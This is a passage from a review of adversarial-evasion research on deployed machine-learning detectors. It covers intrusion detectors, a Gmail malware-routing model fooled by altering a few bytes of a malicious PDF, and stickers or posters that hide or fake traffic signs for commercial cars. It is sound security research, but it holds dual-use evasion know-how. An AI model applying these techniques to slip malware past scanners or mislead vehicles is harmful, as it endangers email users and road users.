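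Bagley and colleagues found the opposite for person detectors, where the smallest models were the easiest to fool. But with fewer features, an attacker has less to alter, and small effects have fewer chances to add up. Part of the improvement may also be illusory, because the researchers credit some of it to neurons that output zero for negative inputs, which hides the gradient from the attacker. Hiding the gradient makes a gradient attack fail but doesn't necessarily make the model harder to fool by other means, as researchers studying obfuscated gradients had warned in 2018.

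### The case for simple changes

Apruzzese and colleagues agree that most published attacks assume too much, but they don't conclude that evasion is impractical. They examine five things an attacker might have and judge how realistic each one is:

| What the attacker might have | How realistic |
|---|---|
| Training data | Unlikely, because the operator or vendor protects it |
| The trained model | Unlikely, because few people can reach the detector |
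| Knowledge of the features | Partial knowledge is realistic, because many detectors use similar ones |
| The detector's answers | A few uncertain answers at most, unless the attacker can buy the product |
| Control over the input | Realistic for the traffic itself, but not for the features calculated from it |

An attack is therefore feasible with only a rough idea of the features and control over one's own traffic, and Apruzzese and colleagues think someone with average skill could carry it out with few resources. Their main example is a 2019 experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, in which the attacker knew some of the features but had no access to the model, the training data or the detector's output. By changing the traffic, the attacker reduced the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%.

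A 30% chance of evading detection is useful to an intruder who needs only one connection. An intruder who needs five would evade detection on all of them only about 0.2% of the time if the outcomes were independent. The real chance would be higher because connections from the same attack resemble each other, but a single alarm might be enough to expose the intruder.

An attacker can also alter malicious traffic without any knowledge of the detector. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi tested this in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (2024), using traffic recorded over several years in an organisation with more than 300 computers. They added small amounts of random data to malicious packets and tested the result on 48 detectors. The traffic had changed since the detectors were trained, as it would in practice. The additions generally lowered the detection rate further, but in some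 cases they made the attack easier to detect.

elShehaby and Matrawy call this one of the most practical attacks in the literature, and they accept that retraining would probably not stop it, since it doesn't use a gradient. They object that it is unreliable, because an attacker without feedback can't tell whether a change has helped or backfired. When they repeated the attack for *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (2024), it gave inconsistent results but could reduce detection. Leaving easily altered features out of the model largely prevented this.

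The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both consider gradient attacks on a protected network unrealistic and blind changes feasible, but they disagree about whether an attacker can rely on blind changes. That depends on how much a failure would hurt the attacker. Someone spreading malware from thousands of infected computers can tolerate many failures, but a spy inside one company may not be able to tolerate any.

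### One changed character

*What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that even adding bytes to packets is more complicated than what a real intruder would do. An intruder would simply run a slightly different command. Verkerken and colleagues collected 316 papers, examined 201 in detail, and found none that had tested this. Researchers usually alter a recording of the traffic instead, and a live network might have delivered the altered packets in a different order or with different timing. The criticism also covers some earlier work by Apruzzese, who is one of the paper's co-authors.

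Researchers ran an experiment on a home network with more than 35 devices, including light bulbs and smart switches. They trained five standard classifiers on 12 hours of normal traffic and on traffic from a tool that guesses passwords. The classifiers detected this attack almost perfectly and raised almost no false alarms. The researchers then changed one character in the command that starts the tool, which altered the traffic but not the purpose of the attack. Four of the five classifiers detected nothing, and the fifth detected 49% of the malicious flows. When the researchers trained the classifiers on the altered version and attacked with the original, three detected nothing and two performed as well as before.

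The results were similar on two public datasets, where the altered traffic came from a simulator. Even when trained on all the attack types in one dataset, the best of the five classifiers detected only 21% of the altered traffic.

This is strong evidence that an intruder can evade a narrowly trained classifier without any mathematics, but weaker evidence that the same method would work against a product. The classifiers had been trained on only one version of the password attack, and they recognised either version almost perfectly if it was in their training data. The intruder also has to guess which version the detector was trained on, and isn't told if the guess is wrong. A server under attack can also count failed logins itself, whatever the traffic looks like.

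Among these experiments, those on the home network also come closest to testing lightweight detectors for connected devices. Some of the classifiers, such as the single decision tree, are simple enough to run on modest hardware. But they analysed recorded traffic from the whole network, and Verkerken and colleagues didn't run them on a light bulb or a router, where limited memory might require fewer features or a smaller model.

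### Public datasets and rebuilt detectors

Most of these experiments test a detector that the researchers built on a public dataset, rather than a commercial product on a customer's files or traffic. Comparisons within one experiment are more likely to hold for real products than the rates themselves. Whether an attacker knows the signatures clearly matters for OBELISK and may well matter for commercial scanners. But the fall from 75% to 25% depends on which 236 signatures Ponte and colleagues chose and which harmless programs they copied data from.

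Realistic data is especially scarce in intrusion detection. Of the 201 papers that Verkerken and colleagues examined, only 12 collected new traffic from a real network. elShehaby and Matrawy report that the dataset they used for the retraining experiment had faulty features and labels, so they had to clean it first. With the cleaned data, their detectors were more than 99% accurate before the attack. A real network contains faulty devices, unusual software and legitimate users who forget their passwords, so a detector there would probably be less accurate even before an attack.

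Ponte and colleagues set their threshold to allow false alarms on about 1% of harmless files, and Li and colleagues used 0.5%, 1% and 2%. A large mail service needs a threshold that produces fewer false alarms, which would also let more altered files through the model. But the service may have defenses that the laboratory versions lack, such as analysts who examine doubtful files and new signatures that arrive within hours of a complaint. The attack success rates measured in the laboratory could therefore be too low or too high for a particular product.

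## A test against Gmail's malware scanning, with Google's permission

Nasr and colleagues directly tested whether laboratory results hold for a commercial detector by attacking Gmail's scanning of attachments. Google gave permission in advance, and the researchers, several of whom worked there, sent the malware only to themselves. Their paper appeared in October 2025 and is probably the fullest published test of a lightweight detector in production.

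### Attacking the router instead of the scanner

The target, Magika, identifies a file's type from 1,536 bytes. Gmail uses this result, along with results from older tools, to choose a specialised scanner to check the file for malware. The attacker starts with a new malicious file that matches no stored signature and alters it so that Magika reports the wrong type. Gmail then sends a malicious PDF, for example, to a scanner for Windows programs, which may miss the malware.

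How much the attacker gains depends on what the right scanner would have caught. *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, a talk by the Google researcher Elie Bursztein, gives figures for Office documents. In 2021, an AI scanner built for such documents was the only one to detect about 36% of the malicious ones that Gmail caught. Both this scanner and others detected another 52%, and only the others detected the remaining 12%. An attacker who could keep documents away from the AI scanner would have got more than a third of these malicious documents past the other scanners.

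Fooling that scanner directly is harder because it extracts the small programs inside a document and analyses their structure, so the attacker has to disguise the harmful code itself. According to Bursztein, criminals routinely sell kits with ready-made malicious documents and evasion techniques for $400 to $5,000. An attacker who targets the router can leave the harmful code unchanged and alter a few bytes elsewhere.

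Google knew about this risk. Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers could use the public model to find small changes to a file that make the model misidentify its type. Gmail adopted Magika anyway because it identified many file types far better than older tools did. The older tools are also easy to fool, and one of them recognised a line of JavaScript only if there were no spaces around the equals sign.

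### A realistic white-box attacker

Google published Magika in February 2024 and used the same parameters in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues suspected that the parameters were the same and confirmed it by sending several files through Gmail and comparing the results with the public model's behaviour. Anyone with a Gmail account could have done the same. Outsiders therefore had both the model and a way to submit inputs, which the survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests few systems give them.

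### From five bytes to one delivered message

The main experiments used 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types that Magika recognised at the time. Nasr and colleagues adapted a method that two of them had helped design to attack chatbots. The method uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect Magika's output, tries other values there, keeps the best change and repeats.

| Test | Files | What counted as success | Result |
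|---|---|---|---|
| Any byte may change | 1,130 files of 113 types | Magika reports a wrong type | About 90% with 5 changed bytes |
| The file must keep working | Seven common formats | Magika reports a wrong type | 90% with 13 changed bytes, 100% with no limit |
| All of Gmail's checks | One malicious PDF | Gmail delivers the file | Delivered |

Five bytes are 0.3% of what Magika reads, and changing fewer than three was enough for more than half of the files. Some of these files may no longer have opened, because the attack could overwrite bytes that the format requires. In the second test, the program could change only the parts that a format leaves free, such as comments and names. This made the attack slightly harder, especially for Office files. Most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 free bytes near the beginning, so the restriction hinders an attacker little.

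The 90% figures count errors by Magika alone, and probably on harmless files. Nasr and colleagues took the files from Magika's test set, from which Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded samples that any antivirus program on the file-checking service VirusTotal flagged. Using harmless files matters little for a model that only identifies file types, although real malware may have a more unusual structure. A bigger problem is that Nasr and colleagues counted any wrong type as a successful attack. If Magika mistakes a Word document for an Excel spreadsheet, Gmail might still send it to a scanner for Office files.

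Nasr and colleagues describe getting one malicious file through Gmail. The paper's abstract could give the impression that 90% of attempts got through, because it mentions the 13 bytes, the 90% and sending malware over Gmail in a single sentence. The file was a PDF that popular antivirus programs had missed, so signatures were unlikely to stop it. Gmail immediately rejects any file whose name ends in .exe, and it appears to send any file whose name ends in .pdf to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika reports. The researchers therefore removed the .pdf extension from the file's name. They also altered the file to get past older file-type tools, then changed the bytes that Magika reads. The message arrived at a second account of theirs.

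The whole chain can therefore fail, but one file isn't enough to estimate how often. It's unclear how much fooling Magika contributed, because Nasr and colleagues don't report a control, such as the same PDF without its extension but with the bytes Magika reads left unchanged. If Gmail had delivered that file too, the adversarial changes would have been unnecessary.

Removing the extension may also leave the attacker with fewer victims. The PDF opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

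### How much the insiders helped

Google supplied the 1,130 files, and Gmail researchers helped construct the malware samples. But the attack used the public model, and Nasr and colleagues say they inferred Gmail's extension rules from its behaviour. A capable outsider could probably have found the same rules by sending test messages, at the risk of losing a few accounts. Google's permission mainly meant that the researchers could send malware legally and that Google could fix the problem before they published.

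It is harder to generalise from this case because of the choice of target. Gmail combined several conditions that help an attacker:

- The exact parameters were public.
- The attacker could write almost any bytes into the file.
- A second account showed whether the file had arrived.
- A small model helped to decide which of the stronger scanners would run.

A company that tested its own product and found no weakness would also have less reason to publish the result. The case is good evidence that a system with all four features can be vulnerable, but it isn't good evidence that such systems are common.

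The last condition may be fairly common. Nasr and colleagues think many security systems depend on components with too little protection against adversarial examples. The fastest versions of OBELISK, Ponte and colleagues' detector, had a similar weakness, because a file could skip the emulator if the static model classified it as harmless with high confidence.

Fratantonio and colleagues reported that Magika had run in Gmail for more than six months without significant concerns. This is only weak evidence that nobody had attacked it, because a malicious file that Magika sends to the wrong scanner doesn't raise an alarm if it passes.

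### Defences that more computing power could beat

Nasr and colleagues then tried to make the router strong enough that it was no longer the weakest part of the system. They assumed that Gmail would switch to a private model and that the attacker would have to rely on transfer attacks. This attacker knows Magika's architecture and training code, and can collect similar files and train substitute models.

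The simplest defence was to train the same model again from a different random starting point. With 10 changed bytes, an attack designed on one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time, compared with at least 90% when the attacker had the real parameters. But an attacker who designed the changes on many substitutes at once recovered most of the difference. Giving the private model a different architecture also made the attack less successful, though the attacker could recover some of the loss by training substitutes with varied architectures.

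Next, they hid part of the preprocessing. The private model still read 1,536 bytes, but from slightly different places in the file that the attacker didn't know. This made transfer from a single substitute much harder. An attacker with up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading from different places, still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker could narrow down the places, and so use fewer substitutes, by sending specially designed test files to the real system.

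Training 4,096 models is a lot of work, even though each one is small. Fratantonio and colleagues needed 6 days and 21 hours to train Magika on one machine with a gaming graphics card, so training 4,096 models would take that machine about 77 years. But accuracy was very high after the first few of the 30 passes through the data. If the attacker stopped after three passes, training would take nearly eight years on one machine, or about four weeks on 100. A state or a well-funded criminal group could afford that, but few others would do that much work to get attachments past one filter.

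Adversarial training had a bigger drawback for Google. When Nasr and colleagues trained the private model on files with up to 10 altered bytes, its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%. With 15 bytes, it fell below 90%. If Gmail's files resembled the test set, a loss of two percentage points would mean two billion more errors per 100 billion files. Attacks that changed more bytes than were altered in the training examples still succeeded nearly every time.

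### Making the public model a worse guide

A company can also change the model it publishes instead of the one it uses. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, proposed a method called similarity unpairing, which continues training the public model with two goals:

minimise L + λ·S

L is the model's usual training error, S is the similarity between its gradient and the private model's gradient, and λ sets the balance between L and S. For Magika, Nasr and colleagues measured S as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so S is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

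The linear detector with 100 features shows why this should help. If all the weights are equal in size, the substitute with the correct sign for 80 of them has a cosine similarity of (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6 with the target. Changes designed using the substitute therefore have 60% of the effect they would have if designed using the real weights. At a similarity of 0, they would have no net effect.

Unpairing reduced transfer from the public model and barely affected its accuracy. But an attacker who knew about the defence could use the same procedure to train more substitutes, and changes that fooled all of them transferred well again.

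### One round of encryption

The defence Google deployed uses a secret key and borrows from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. AES normally runs for at least ten rounds, each of which substitutes and rearranges the bytes and combines them with key material. Gmail's version of Magika divides its input into 96 blocks, applies a single round to each, and classifies the scrambled bytes.

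The model can still recognise file types because it learned from files scrambled with the same key. Identical blocks are always scrambled in the same way, so a pattern typical of PDF files becomes a different but consistent pattern. A substitute trained with another key learns other patterns, so its gradient is a poor guide to which bytes to change. More rounds of encryption reduced accuracy significantly, since full encryption would make even slightly different blocks look unrelated.

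Nasr and colleagues tested this defense against an attacker with 512 substitute models, each with its own key. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only about 20% of the time. Some of these successes may be ordinary errors, because the defended model also makes mistakes when many bytes change at random. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. For 100 billion files a week, that is less than 28 hours of processor time, which a single processor could easily handle.

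### More bytes, more guesses, or the key

The figure of 50 bytes makes the defence look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues concede that a motivated attacker could change more bytes. Most common formats have room for hundreds more, and the defended model can fail when many bytes change at random. The defence still stops the attacker from checking a file on their own computer before sending it.

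An attacker may not need gradients. Nasr and colleagues mention the view that real attackers don't compute them, and accept that random trial and error might also work here. They don't report how many attempts it would take, but an attacker with the public model on their own computer could make a million attempts in about 96 minutes on one processor, at 5.77 milliseconds each. Against a private model, each attempt requires sending a message through Gmail, and Google can block an account that sends thousands of odd attachments. Nasr and colleagues still accept that an attacker with a large enough budget could succeed this way.

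A white-box attacker who obtained the private parameters and the key would also still succeed. Google would then have to train a new model, because the old one works only on files scrambled with the old key. Retraining takes days but can run automatically, so the key is fairly close to the kind of secret that Carlini and colleagues accept, one that the defender can easily replace.

Their other condition is that an attacker can't extract the secret through queries. Someone who could see the scrambled bytes could easily break a single round of AES, but an outsider sees at most whether a message arrives. Nasr and colleagues don't report trying to recover the key through queries. Earlier work on images gives some reason for caution. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambled pictures with a secret key and relied on the attacker not having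 it. According to *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), attacks designed for an earlier defence of this kind could bypass it.

### Whether to publish a production model

In their 2024 announcement, Fratantonio and colleagues said they published Magika to help other software identify files more accurately and to give researchers a reliable way to identify file types at scale. Nasr and colleagues argue that although publication made the attack easier, it also improved security by letting researchers study a real system and develop a better defence for it. They released the code for the defence and kept the attack code private.

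The case against publishing is that it gives attackers an excellent substitute for free. Hong and colleagues examined 19 pairs of image classifiers, each a large model for a server and a compact version for phones. An attacker who had the compact version needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large one. Cutting an attack from 1,000 queries to ten could nearly double the number of systems it can run against, according to survey figures from Grosse and colleagues. But the attackers in Hong and colleagues' experiment could see the large model's scores, which many services don't reveal.

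The company can solve this problem by training the public model separately, with different data and a different architecture, which Hong and colleagues call a trivial solution. An attacker could have built such a model without help, so publishing it adds no risk. But the company then has to maintain two training processes, and a compact model trained this way is usually less accurate than one derived from the large model.

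The Gmail experiments suggest that the main mistake was using the published model in production, rather than publishing it. When an attacker with one substitute model changed 10 bytes, having the production parameters raised the success rate from 35% to at least 90%. An attacker with hundreds of substitutes gained much less from having them. By adding the key, Google could keep the model public while removing most of its value for attacking Gmail.

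Other users of Magika don't get this protection automatically. The project's documentation lists VirusTotal and abuse.ch, a site that tracks malware, as users. VirusTotal can use the file type to decide which files to send to an AI tool that analyses code, so a misidentified malicious script could fail to reach it. Any operator that runs the public parameters unchanged faces the same white-box attacker that Gmail did. Operators can train their own model with a secret key, but Google hasn't released its training data, so they would need to collect roughly 10,000 examples of each binary file type, and more for text formats.

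### Changes since the test

Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks no longer work against Gmail, whose model now differs from the public one. The public model has also changed. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), published that November, describes a faster program that recognises more than 200 file types and has over a million downloads a month, but it doesn't mention adversarial examples. Google's *Releases* (2026) lists only installation and compatibility changes for version 1.0.2.

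The figures of 5 and 13 bytes belong to an older model. The source code in Google's *magika 1.1.0* shows that the public model now reads only the beginning and end of a file, so fooling it may take more or fewer changed bytes. *MimeLens* (2026), a June paper on identifying file fragments, used version 1.1 as its main point of comparison. The model's parameters are still public, so an attacker can measure how many bytes it takes on their own computer.

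## Road tests of attacks on traffic sign recognition in commercial cars

The researchers who tested commercial cars had no help from the manufacturers, unlike the team that attacked Gmail. They put altered signs beside a test track or in a car park, drove past, and recorded which sign the car reported.

In traffic sign recognition, a camera behind the windscreen sends video to a model in the car, which detects stop signs, speed limits and similar signs. The car shows the result on its dashboard, and some cars also act on it. An attacker may want to hide a real sign, make the car detect a sign that isn't there, or make it misclassify one sign as another.

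### Stop-sign stickers and a moving camera

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a stop sign. A model misread the sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had built this model themselves and had full access to it, rather than testing a car's own system. They also gave it only a small picture cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in a view of the whole street.

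Earlier that month, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) had argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's camera captures a sign from many distances, and that the car will misread an altered sign only within a small range of them. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them. YOLO detected signs altered by one method only 45% as often as unaltered ones in photographs taken from half a metre away, but 96% as often in those taken from a metre and a half.

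In October, the same researchers ran two standard detectors on the photographs and videos of the stickered signs. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that both detectors found these signs about as well as ordinary ones. By December, three of the four researchers had fooled both detectors, although they needed large changes to the sign (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). This result contradicted their claim from five months earlier that nobody needed to worry, but their point about distance has held up better.

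### One real car and 1,500 candidate signs

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, were the first to report fooling a commercial system. The team, from the car electronics supplier Harman International, altered speed limit signs using models they had trained themselves. At first they expected fewer than 5% of the signs to fool the car, so they screened the signs before printing any. They showed about 1,500 on a television, photographed the screen from different angles and distances, and tested the photographs on another of their own models. About 100 signs fooled that model in more than 90% of the views.

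The researchers printed some of the 100 best candidates and drove the car around a track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. If 40% of all 100 would have worked, that would be 40 signs out of 1,500, or less than 3%, although some of the rejected signs might have worked too. This low yield matters little to an attacker who needs only one sign and can screen candidates indoors.

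The figure also depends on what Morgulis and colleagues counted as a success. They included cases where the car's sign recognition froze for about a minute, but not cases where the car ignored the sign, even though someone who wanted to hide a speed limit would count an ignored sign as a success.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. By agreement with the manufacturers, the paper doesn't reveal which result belongs to which car.

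The researchers concentrated on hiding signs. They selected the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests:

- *RP2* is a version of the 2017 stickers adapted to detectors.
- *SIB* dates from 2019 and also uses stickers.
- *FTE* comes from Jia and Lu (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, and had worked on one commercial car of an undisclosed model.

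Nobody had published the code for these attacks, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. Against the original target models, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain failures on the cars.

Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the cars' models, so they designed every sticker using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They tested on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from about 50 metres away. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which made five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and the two detectors,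 there were 30 combinations, and the researchers made three passes for each.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign on all three drives. In the other two, the attack hid the sign every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. Both successes were against the stop sign on the same car, which still recognised the altered speed limit signs. The published transfer rates did not predict which attack would work. An RP2 sticker produced one of the successes, although RP2 had the lowest published rate of the three attacks (18.9%). FTE had the highest (89.8%) and failed on every car.

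Three drives are too few to establish the success rate of any single combination, since an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. But the 28 combinations add up to 84 failures. If these attacks had worked even 5% of the time on average, the chance of at least one success would have been about 99%. The low overall rate is therefore well supported for these cars under these conditions.

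It is less clear how many other cars the results apply to. Wang and colleagues estimate that they cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They tested only four brands but, to protect the manufacturers, name five possible models, and the estimate includes the sales of all five brands. Without the untested brand, the share would fall to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. Even this lower range assumes every car of a brand has the same system.

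The 6.67% is also the success rate for an attacker who picks a car, a sign and a sticker at random. An attacker who owns the same model as the intended victim can try all six stickers and use one that works. At least one sticker worked on one of the five pairs of car and sign (20%). Five pairs are a small sample, but 20% is a better estimate of this attacker's chance of success. Somebody who puts a sticker on a roadside sign to affect any passing car would have a success rate closer to 6.67%.

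### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars did more than classify individual frames. They parked each car, displayed an ordinary sign in its view for one or three seconds, and removed the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, and cleared it from memory only after passing that place. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically discards a lost object within three seconds.

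This memory makes hiding a sign harder, because the car remembers a sign after detecting it once, so the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Faking a sign becomes easier, since the attacker needs to succeed only once.

Suppose the car has 20 such moments on its way to the sign and that they are independent. A sticker that works 90% of the time at each moment has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of hiding the sign throughout. A poster that the model classifies as a stop sign 10% of the time at each moment has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of causing at least one false detection. To hide a real sign on half of all approaches, the sticker would have to work about 96.6% of the time at each moment.

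The moments in a real approach aren't independent, since the light may stay the same throughout. If the outcome depended entirely on the light that day, the 90% sticker would hide the sign on 90% of approaches and the 10% poster would work on only 10%. Real approaches fall between full independence and full dependence, so the calculation exaggerates the difference but has the direction right.

The speed of the test also matters. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. If the slow approach gives the car 20 chances to detect the sign, the faster one gives it about three, and the 90% sticker would then hide the sign throughout the approach 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues drove slowly because of the car park's speed limit, but this probably made the signs easier to detect, so the same stickers might work better on an ordinary road.

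Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without it recognised the stop sign despite all six stickers, and the car that two stickers fooled had memory. The cars' models may have been too different from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for most of the attacks to transfer.

### From frames to whole approaches

Most earlier papers reported the average share of frames in which an attack worked. Wang and colleagues propose a measure that takes memory into account. They divide the distance d over which the model can detect an ordinary sign into n equal stretches, and measure the share of frames f in which the attack works in each. A car that travels at speed v and needs a time t to memorise a sign has m = d/(v × t) chances to do so. The estimated success rates are:

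hiding a sign = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

showing a fake sign = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

For example, a car approaches a sign from 30 metres at 10 metres per second and needs half a second to memorise it. This gives the car six chances to memorise the sign, two in each of three stretches. If a hiding attack works in 90%, 80% and 30% of the frames in these stretches, the average is 67%. But the attack must work all six times, so its estimated success rate is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3)², or about 5%. A fake sign with the same three rates would succeed almost every time, because the car needs to memorise it only once.

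The researchers knew that one second was long enough for the cars but didn't know the minimum, so they averaged the result over times from 0.05 seconds to one second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The table shows the results for hiding a stop sign from public models, with the transfer figures averaged over six target models.

| Attack | White-box, average share of frames | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, average share of frames | Transfer, whole approach |
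|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even if the attacker had access to the model, two of the three attacks would rarely hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, because RP2 worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres and FTE in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. SIB worked in at least 56% of frames in every distance range, and its 45.1% success rate against memory would be a serious failure rate for a safety feature. Memory therefore makes hiding a sign harder but not impossible, and an attacker who knows about it can improve an attack at the distances where it is weakest instead of improving its average.

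RP2 and FTE fool fewer frames in the transfer tests than in the white-box tests, but they succeed more often over whole approaches. One or two models that an attack fools at every distance can considerably raise an average over six models.

### Fake signs

The measure predicts that faking a sign should be much easier than hiding a real one. SIB also has a version that makes a poster look like a stop sign to a detector. Its estimated success rate is 87.6% for a white-box attacker and 64.2% for a transfer attacker, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding. Refinements add little, since one technique increased the share of frames in which a fake sign worked by more than 20%, but raised the estimated success rate over a whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

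In a UC Irvine press release (2025), lead researcher Ningfei Wang says that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". UC Irvine also warns that stickers can confuse self-driving vehicles, and mentions Waymo's robotaxis. But the researchers tested ordinary consumer cars, didn't try fake signs on any of them, and found that most of their stickers had no effect.

Two members of the same team later helped test fake signs on real cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used an image generator to make posters that people see as street art or a logo but a model detects as a traffic sign. They designed the posters using a public detector and printed them 60 centimetres wide. They drove two commercial cars past the posters ten times in each scenario, with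 the poster either straight ahead or to the side, and moved the car away after each run to clear its memory. In 97% of the runs, the cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing.

The measure predicts this result, which is much stronger than any from the hiding attacks. But the researchers didn't show the cars any of the older, cruder posters, so the test can't separate the effect of the new method from the effect of choosing an easier goal.

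An attacker could also put up an ordinary copy of a real sign, which needs no machine learning. The poster's advantage is that people may not recognise it as a sign. When Ma and colleagues asked 121 people, 21% saw a real sign in the poster, compared with 90% for an actual sign. Only 41% thought they might come across such an image in daily life, so many people would probably find it odd.

### From the dashboard to the brakes

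A wrong symbol on the dashboard doesn't necessarily change how the car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, had already tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from detectors affect driving. They printed full-size signs using earlier attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each of four public detectors found the sign at each distance. They then put a simulated self-driving car on a virtual road and deleted some of its stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. The rest of the simulated system tracked the sign, planned the route and controlled the car.

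The five combinations of attack and detector had fooled the detectors in about 45% of frames on average, and the best had reached 71.2%. Yet the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, because it had always registered the sign before it had to start braking. At 30 mph, for example, the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames from 15 to 20 metres away despite the SIB stickers.

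The 71.2% average success rate for RP2 on YOLOv2 also overstates the effect of the stickers. The average covers nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest, beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 didn't detect the ordinary stop sign either. Those ranges contributed success rates of almost 100% that had nothing to do with the stickers. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The stickers reduced detection only within 10 metres.

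The car also has to detect a fake sign in time to react. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, the car stopped for their poster in all ten runs, but never for posters made with older methods. The detector recognised one of the older posters, SIB, only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes another simulation, in which a pedestrian carried an adversarial patch. The driving software reported more stop signs than pedestrians, but the car never stopped for these signs. A brief detection may be enough to make a car display a sign on its dashboard, but the simulated cars needed more than that to brake.

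### An attacker who plans for the whole system

The stickers tested in the 2023 simulation and on the four cars were all designed without considering the rest of the system. In the second half of the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues present SysAdv, a method for designing stickers that takes it into account. SysAdv leaves out distances at which the car can no longer stop in time and focuses on those between the point where the detector first picks up the sign and the point where braking starts. It also gives more weight to small images of the sign, because the car is far from the sign for most of its approach.

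With the new stickers, the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign rose by about 70 percentage points on average, but the increase varied with speed. With the FTE attack on YOLOv5, the share rose from 0% to 100% at 35 mph, but only to 10% at 25 mph, even after a further adjustment. A faster car has to start braking earlier, when the sign is still small in the picture and easier to hide. The earlier finding of no effect therefore applies only to attacks that weren't designed for a moving car.

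This attacker still had full access to the detector, and the simulated car quickly dropped a lost sign. SysAdv also worked when the tracker kept a lost sign for 40 frames, but the researchers didn't test it on a car with spatial memory, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. Such a car would need to detect the sign only once on its approach, at any distance. *AdROD* (2026) describes an outdoor test in which a car with the researchers' own camera approached a real stop sign that carried a SysAdv patch. The patch became effective against an unprotected YOLO detector only from frame 126. If the detector had found the sign before then, a car with spatial memory would have kept it in memory.

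Nobody has combined all these advantages of an attacker in tests on commercial cars. An attacker could buy the same model as the victim, learn its memory and braking distance, and try new stickers until one hid the sign throughout an approach at normal speed. Morgulis and colleagues screened many candidates and found several that worked reliably, so an attacker might also succeed after many tries. The 6.67% success rate is therefore a good estimate for stickers taken from published papers, but probably too low for somebody willing to do this work. Many attackers wouldn't bother, because removing or covering the sign is easier.

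### Maps, updates and newer driving software

The signs on the car park roof were temporary, so no map could have contained them. A real stop sign may be on a map, and a car that compares its camera's detections with a map could recognize that the camera had missed the sign. Such a car would also be harder to fool with a fake sign, because the map would not contain it. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested make this comparison.

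Wang and colleagues reported their results to all four manufacturers, including the maker of the car that two stickers had fooled. A software update could have fixed that weakness or introduced others. The later test by Ma and colleagues covered only fake signs, so it is not evidence for or against the finding that most hiding attacks fail.

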